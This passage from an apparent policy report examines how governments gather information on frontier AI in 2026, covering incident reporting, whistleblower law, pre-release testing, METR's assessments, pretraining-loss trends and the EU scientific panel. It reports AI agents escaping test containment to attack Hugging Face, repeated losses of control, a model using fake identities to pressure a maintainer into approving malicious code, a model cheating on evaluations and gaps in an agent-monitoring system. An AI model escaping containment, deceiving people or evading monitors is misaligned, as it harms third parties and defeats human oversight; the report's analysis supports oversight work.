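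Winter and Bullock describe the total burden as about five companies each sending the Bureau one email every few months. This leaves out the work of preparing the answers, which lawyers and security staff would have had to check. But the companies were already running the tests and protecting the weights, so the burden was probably still small. None of the AI companies concerned objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that the government must handle the information securely.

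The resistance came from conservatives who disputed the legal basis. President Biden's executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and critics thought this stretched the law too far. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the government later abandoned the rule. The rule failed even though the companies it covered accepted it, which counts against the view that measures are easy to keep when their burdens are light. A reporting requirement that rests on an executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it, and Congress could have made this one much more durable through legislation.

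### Who learned what after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI test of the agents' ability to hack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and reached five customer datasets.

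The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against the company in November. In a commentary for LawAI, Arnold and Llerena argue that the episode shows a need for better information-sharing requirements.

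California's new law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The state said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, which published Pho's article, that the state does not expect AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident under the law.

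New York's law was not yet in force, and it would probably not have covered the break-in either, because it largely borrows California's definitions. The EU Code more plausibly covers it, since it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. However, the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. OpenAI had built some of the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased model, so a company in its position could dispute how far the duty went.

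None of the ordinary deadlines would have helped anyone stop the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline is longer than the attack lasted, and the 72 hours start only once the company knows about the incident, which its own monitoring may miss. Hugging Face could have reported the attack under SB 53, which also requires the state to take reports from the public, but it did not know at first whose agents were involved. Incident reports are mainly useful for preventing the next incident, and a delay of a week or two may do little harm there if someone studies the reports and other companies hear about the weakness.

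Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from OpenAI and outside investigators it gave access to. No law required this much openness. But the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew, and when, so OpenAI could keep the most damaging question out of the investigation. An authority with its own legal powers would not have needed to accept that condition.

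OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, blamed Newsom for preferring the narrower SB 53. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, had praised SB 53's narrow scope because it let the state base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. By that standard, there is now a good case for also requiring developers to report near misses, meaning incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation authorities have long collected such reports because they learn much more from them than from crashes alone.

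*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reaches a similar conclusion about the law's first year. It calls SB 53 a critical first step that has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, but says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On this evidence, the law has been more reliable at producing documents than warnings. California must also settle which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should separate urgent incident reports from minor ones. It needs more people who can evaluate models, and a plan for AI that fully automates its own development.

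### Information that companies give up under pressure

Attorney General Rob Bonta had a stronger tool than SB 53's reporting system, the subpoena, which is a legal demand for information. He opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

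These are one side's figures in a lawsuit, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. If the figures are roughly right, anyone who relied on publication would have known about at most a third of the incidents. In the previous section's worked example, *q* was the chance that an authority sees a danger and intervenes in time. An authority that saw one danger in three, and was 90 per cent reliable at each of judging, deciding and acting, would have a *q* of about 0.25. That is barely enough to make the option worthwhile when the chance of danger is 10 per cent. The figures also weaken the worry that wider reporting would overwhelm officials, since an office could surely read 80 short reports from one company.

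A subpoena is slow and easy to resist. Investigators issue one after something has gone wrong, and they have to know what to ask for. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. He sued on 16 November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the competition law, so the court orders it requests matter more than the penalties. Federal investigators were becoming more active too. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, would probably escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

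The White House asked for faster warnings without passing a rule. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

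In April, Winter and Bullock thought the Trump administration was unlikely to replace the abandoned reporting rule. They were right about the rule, since the task force's first official meeting discussed no new laws or regulations, but the administration's attitude to incident reporting changed quickly after an incident occurred. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may well comply, but they have no legal definition of what to report or by when, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report.

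### Employees who see a danger before the government does

Whistleblowers can tell an authority about dangers that its reporting forms don't cover. Californian law protects most employees of frontier companies by forbidding employers from punishing anyone who reports a violation of federal, state or local law. Winter and Bullock explain that this leaves a gap, because an AI system can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal but might have caused significant harm.

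SB 53 closes part of this gap by protecting people who disclose a catastrophic risk, but only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" such risks. An engineer on another team who learned of the same danger would not qualify. California alleges that in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the testing environment. If a member of OpenAI's infrastructure staff had spotted those signs and told the government, SB 53 might not have protected them, because of their job and because the danger might not have counted as catastrophic. Other Californian law would have protected them only if they reasonably believed that someone had broken a law.

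The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the bill in 2025 with support from both parties. It would forbid retaliation against people who tell an appropriate government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the developer has broken no law. Other industries have had similar protection for years. The Federal Railroad Safety Act, for instance, covers reports of any "hazardous safety or security condition". Congress had not passed Grassley's bill when Winter and Bullock urged it to in April 2026. If the bill is still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

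The bill would impose few new duties on companies, although some might have to defend themselves against frivolous claims from former employees. It is harder to predict how much information the bill would produce. An employee with valuable shares and close friends at the company may stay quiet whatever the law says, and a warning helps only if the official who receives it can understand it. Even so, the bill is one of the least burdensome measures available, and it can reveal deliberate concealment, which a company's own reports cannot be expected to do.

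The EU has a similar gap. Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but they generally do not protect people who report a danger when no EU law has been broken. Most frontier developers are in the United States, so closing the European gap would help less than closing the American one. Winter and Bullock still favor closing it, in case a European company later develops dangerous capabilities.

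### Sharing within and between governments

Information that reaches one office may be useless if it never reaches the one with the power to act. The United States divides responsibility for AI among many agencies, and Winter and Bullock argue that these agencies need a secure system for sharing sensitive information before an emergency. They also argue that governments should make clear that companies can share specified safety information with each other without breaking competition law. In a case like the July break-in, such sharing could warn other developers about a weakness in their own test environments.

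Sharing information within government can also go wrong. The US centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Reporting directly to the president's staff could speed up a response. But testers who answer informally to politicians may feel pressure to soften inconvenient findings, and informal reporting makes it hard to establish later who knew what.

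Allied governments can check each other's work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has shared results from its tests of unreleased models with its US counterpart, and the two have run some tests together. Both depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the US centre had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

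In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic appeared to have complied already, since it had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model.

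A model that is very good at finding software flaws could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the US government might reasonably want time to fix its own systems before more people have access. But AISI is an ally's security institute with long experience of testing such models. If the US review ends shortly before release, British testers have little time to find what the Americans missed, and Britain has little time to prepare its own defences.

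The restriction was brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain had one of the best-funded testing bodies in the world, but a request from another government was enough to keep a frontier model from it. AISI's access remains voluntary, so a similar request could interrupt it again.

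## Testing models and tracking the pace of development

A reporting system passes on what companies already know, and a company about to launch a product may not search very hard for reasons to delay it. An authority can gather its own evidence by testing what models can do. It can also track how fast models are improving, which gives it some idea of how long it has before the next model.

### A government test before release

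An executive order of June 2026 asks AI companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). National security agencies can get early access to the models that are best at hacking, but the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). In August, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

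In a test of this kind, the company gives officials access to the unreleased model. Testers who receive the finished product, with all its filters, learn how well the filters work but not what the model could do for someone who stole it and removed them. The testers set tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, supply software tools and record how far the model gets. By comparing its score with those of earlier models and human experts, they can judge whether it would make a real attack much easier. The company can use the findings to fix weaknesses before release, and government agencies can use them to repair their own systems.

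It is hard to say how closely the American tests follow this pattern, because the White House has kept its framework secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether a participating company may share its model with other governments. Conner nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and few companies would want to launch a model against the government's wishes. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* raises the opposite worry, that developers may not volunteer because they cannot tell what they would get in return.

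The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions, but the public can't verify a test that hasn't been published. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details of a hacking test could help hackers, but that is little reason to hide which models were tested.

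Winter and Bullock observe that almost nobody publicly opposes more investment in testing, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested a larger role for the US testing centre. They value testing partly as practice, because an agency that runs tests now will be better at running them in an emergency.

### Government evaluators, private verifiers and hired auditors

A 2026 review of Anthropic showed that outside testers can learn a great deal when a company cooperates. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent more than eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is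 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's AI models.

Anthropic could decline requests and remove confidential material from the published report. It removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contribution.

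Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is serious, since a detailed public account of how to speed up AI research could make the race worse. But it justifies withholding the evidence only from competitors, not from a government office that can keep it secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

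The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the US House of Representatives outlined in November, might create such a reader. One sponsor promised "an outside set of eyes" in the press release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The publication Transformer reported in December that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

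A government could instead approve private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to check developers against standards it sets. Or it could require each developer to hire an auditor, much as companies hire accountants to examine their books.

| | Government evaluators inside companies | Approved private verifiers | Auditors hired by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially complete, if the law grants it | Whatever the law makes companies show an approved body | Whatever the contract allows |
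| Expertise | Hard to recruit on government pay, but daily contact teaches a lot | Can pay market salaries and compare several companies | Similar to that of verifiers, but the client chooses the questions |
| Independence | No fees from the company, but a risk of political pressure or of growing too close to its staff | Weak if companies can shop for the most lenient verifier | Weakest, since a harsh auditor may lose the client |
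| Cost | Permanent staff and secure offices | Fees, plus officials to check the verifiers | Mostly fees |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Usually developers | The developer |

What an evaluator is called probably matters less than who chooses it and who can deny it access. METR took no fee and controlled its own methods, so it was more independent than a hired auditor, but the company could still cancel part of the inquiry. A government could remove much of the conflict of interest in private arrangements by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the verifiers itself. Winter and Bullock think audits would be a fairly small burden if the auditors protected trade secrets, and note that some leading companies have asked for auditing requirements.

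Government evaluators with a legal right to records seem the best choice for finding dangers that a company would rather hide. This would not need many staff. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks, so two similar reviews a year at each of five companies would take about 280 person-weeks, or the time of six full-time people. Even several times that number would cost very little by government standards. Finding people who can do the work and protecting them from political pressure are harder than paying for them.

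### What a test can miss

A test can prove that a model has an ability much more easily than it can prove that the model lacks one, because the testers may have chosen the wrong tools or allowed too few attempts. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, contains a possible example. Epoch AI used four measures to look for the acceleration that arrived with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one measure showed no acceleration. The test behind that measure gave each model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which might explain why its result differed from the others.

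A government tester could make the same mistake on a larger scale, because developers can run their own models with much more computing power. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that companies have something like 10,000 times as much of it as the public. That figure is rough, but even if the gap were far smaller, an agency on a tight budget would be testing a weaker system than the one the company uses.

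Testers also need to know whether their results are misleading. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR sent the company an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model. The answers made METR more confident in its measurements, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). METR also judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, although it caught the model cheating many times. A tester who can use a model but can't question its developer would have a weaker basis for such a judgment.

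Thirty days is a short time to test a model. To fit the 28 person-weeks that METR spent at Anthropic into that period, an agency would need six or seven people working on one question about one company. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so the released version may differ from the one tested. If testers find something alarming in the last week, they have little time to check it.

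Tests can also cause problems. Anthropic says that during a test by AISI, its Claude Mythos 5 model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI says its investigations have not found evidence of real-world harm. Models are becoming harder to oversee, so an authority should expect its methods to miss more over time unless it improves them.

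### Signs that development is speeding up

An authority can start by tracking computing power, asking developers for the size and start date of each large training run. Records of where the chips are would also help it enforce a halt. But computing power is only an input, and developers keep building more capable models with the same amount.

To estimate gains in training efficiency, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 model with about one forty-fourth of the computing power. The same reduction would let a developer match a model just above California's threshold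 of 10²⁶ calculations while staying below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The experiment used about ten million times less computing power than California's threshold, so the exact factors may not hold for frontier models.

Capability scores measure the result more directly. METR's best-known score is the time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a person two hours.

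A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the effect of uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An authority can therefore put more trust in the trend than in a claim that a particular model has reached, say, a 40-hour horizon.

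Another option is to combine many tests into one score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Anthropic has its own version, and METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when the data included models from all developers. Such scores also become less useful as models approach full marks. In its full title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

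None of these scores measures how much of the research AI is doing, which matters most for how much time an authority will have. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed among themselves about the share. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, so an authority that counted only chips and calculations would have missed the change.

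Staff impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in an informal poll in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still wait weeks for a training run, and it may lead nowhere. METR estimated that, overall, the models themselves were improving about twice as fast, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training on its own.

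There is also a more ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that to AI doing the research, because AI wasn't good enough then. Anthropic's later acceleration might have the same cause, a year later. If so, an authority would see a one-time increase in speed instead of a process that feeds on itself. Another year of data would help settle the question, but an authority with access to the company could find out sooner by asking which recent improvements AI had produced.

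### METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining loss, a measure that companies do not usually disclose. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 50 per cent gives 0.69 and one of 25 per cent gives 1.39, so a lower number is better. The loss is the average of these numbers over all the words, or pieces of words, in a test text.

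OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped other developers would adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

METR analysed the figures two days later. The data covered 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022. The test text was code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had held out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

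The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code grew by about 2 per cent a year before the break and by about 17 per cent a year after it. According to these trend lines, loss fell more between February and November 2026 than in the previous three years.

An authority could reasonably infer that OpenAI's pretraining had changed a great deal and that plans based on the pace of 2025 were out of date, but it could not infer the cause of the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a backlog of research and computing power then produced results all at once. If so, the fast pace should end when the backlog runs out. If AI is instead responsible for the improvements, the pace could continue or increase. To tell which explanation is right, an authority would want to know how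 much computing power each model used, when its training began and where the main improvements came from, which it cannot learn from the slope alone.

The break may also be partly due to how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it and that OpenAI admits the test text was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into pieces, and the graph may not correct for that. These are good reasons to repeat the measurement on other text before drawing firm conclusions.

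Loss can also give false reassurance. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. An authority that watched only loss would have thought very little was happening. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

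In 2026 the measures disagreed in the opposite direction, with loss breaking its trend while two capability indexes did not. To explain this, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they turn longer answers into better results, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Their note had received less review than METR's usual reports.

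The main advantage of loss is that a developer knows it before post-training is finished and can use it to forecast how strong the model will be (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a cap on capabilities.

Two companies' published loss curves are not directly comparable, because their models divide text differently and learn from different data. An authority could make a better comparison by keeping a secret collection of text, having each developer's base models predict it, and calculating the loss per character. It would have to replace the text regularly in case some of it ended up in the training data.

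### Monitoring models already in use inside companies

A test shortly before release comes too late for anything that happens while a model is working inside the company, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Public releases can also give a misleading picture of the pace of development. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still believe that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate, but that the unreleased models made this belief very hard to maintain.

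METR used the date a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Brinsa calls this one of the most useful dates in the assessment. The same date would be a sensible starting point for continuous monitoring. A company would tell the authority before a new model went into wide internal use, and testers would examine the model then and again after major upgrades. Between tests, the authority would receive regular figures on training runs, loss, capability scores and the research tasks that AI performs.

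An authority would need more than figures. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it learned more about Anthropic's pace than about what a particular model might do. An authority would also need to inspect the systems companies use to monitor their own agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI had in place up to 21 July and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

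Regular access would also show an authority how sure a company is of its public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version of the same report added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both versions may have been honest, but the difference matters a great deal to an authority waiting for the speed-up to reach 2.

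The outside check also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. That delay is longer than the most dangerous stage of development in Li Gan's scenario, which lasts three months.

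## Expert bodies that interpret the evidence

An official who receives a test score or a loss curve still has to work out what it means and whether to act on it. Governments divide this work among testing, advisory and decision-making bodies. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, testers would try to reproduce the agents' escape and estimate how often it would happen and how much damage it could do. Advisers would compare the results with incidents at other companies and judge how worried the government should be. The deciding authority would weigh the danger against the downsides of intervening, check its legal powers, and issue an order or leave the company alone.

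Having different bodies run the tests, interpret the results and make the decisions makes mistakes easier to catch. An office that has already cleared a model for release has a reason to play down a bad result from a later test, whereas an outside tester does not. But separation causes delay, since advisers need time to understand the tests and officials need time to understand the advice.

Separate bodies are little help when all the experts make the same mistake. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which underestimated solar power for more than a decade, repeatedly forecasting that growth would level off while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. At that rate an industry doubles about every three years, so the Agency had plenty of time to notice its error. Advisers who underestimated AI's growth in the same way might have only a few months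 to notice.

### The British, American and European bodies

Britain's AISI and the American CAISI test models and advise their governments. The European AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act. It can test a model itself before the Commission decides what to do about it.

| | AISI | CAISSI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Tests frontier models and studies their risks | Tests frontier models for the Commerce Department | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
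| Legal basis | Government decision, with no AI law behind it | Executive decision and voluntary agreements with companies | AI Act |
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical | Very small, with no permanent director | More than 140 in June 2026, about half of them in the two enforcement units |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory on request since August 2026 |

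The figures for AISI's staff and the AI Office's funding come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The American figure comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, which puts CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. The claim that AISI has about ten times as much money is therefore slightly too high, although exchange rates and different ways of counting could explain the difference. Using AISI's initial £100 million ($135 million) would give a ratio of more than 13, but that was not a yearly budget.

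Even a ratio of eight is striking when most frontier developers are American. CAISI's $10 million budget understates what the US government can do, because national security agencies also examine models, but it is still tiny for the main civilian testing body.

The AI Office has by far the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies that refuse (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Before then it relied on companies cooperating voluntarily, much as AISI and CAISSI still do.

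The 36 people in Stan's title work in the unit that evaluates advanced models. A month earlier, the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). By either count, most of the Office's employees do other work, such as supporting robotics research and promoting European AI. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 people for the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 110 if all were filled. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that these two units needed at least 200.

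The AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, according to an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about computing power and test results. A legal right to see a model is much less useful without experts who can judge the quality of the company's own tests.

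### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel advises on how to evaluate and classify general-purpose models and can formally warn the Office about a dangerous one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the rules for choosing the panel's members and handling its warnings.

The European Commission publishes a call for applications and selects members for their expertise. It must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from those countries, so no more than 12 of the 60 members can come from elsewhere, including the United States and Britain. The Commission lists 11 such members, among them the Canadian deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Members serve for two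 years and can be reappointed.

Members cannot work for an AI developer during their term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Former employees of AI developers can serve, and one of the American members, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Excluding former employees would make the panel look more independent, but the panel would lose many of the people who know how these companies work.

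A formal warning is called a qualified alert. The regulation and the European Commission's *Article 90*, the relevant part of the AI Act, create the following procedure:

1. Members can begin preparing an alert on their own initiative. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
2. If they need confidential documents from the developer, the member in charge of the task can ask the AI Office to obtain them. At least a third of the panel must support the request, and the Office has two weeks to accept or refuse it.
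3. A simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60, must vote for the alert.
4. The alert must name a point of contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. It must also include any other information the panel considers relevant.
5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers, which range from demanding information to restricting a model. If it chooses to act, it must first inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented. Otherwise it closes the alert.

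The Office must respond to an alert, but it doesn't have to do what the panel wants. The regulation requires it to give reasons for refusing a request for documents, but not for closing an alert. The Office can also ask the panel for more information, and the two weeks start only once the panel has supplied it.

The majority vote protects developers from alerts that only a few alarmed experts support, and it makes an alert hard to dismiss. But only the member in charge and two contributors may see confidential documents that the Office obtains for them. The other 57 members would have to vote on evidence that most of them had never seen, and cautious members might reasonably vote no.

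The pay rules may also discourage alerts. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests, but alerts that members start themselves do not seem to qualify, so the panel's most independent work could be its only unpaid work. Paying for any alert that a third of the members agreed to investigate would cost very little.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November and mentions no alerts. This is good evidence rather than proof, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not specifically mention alerts.

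Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to use the panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025, when developers' duties began, until it gained its full powers a year later. But applications to join the panel stayed open until mid-September 2025, and the Commission appointed the members only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

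So far the panel has been more useful as an adviser than as a source of alerts. It held a special meeting on 9 October about AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, and then contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked for information about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The panel did not need to send an alert, because the incidents were already in the news. An alert would matter more for a danger that the Office had overlooked or preferred to ignore, and the panel has not yet shown whether it would send one in that situation.

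### Why governments struggle to hire AI experts

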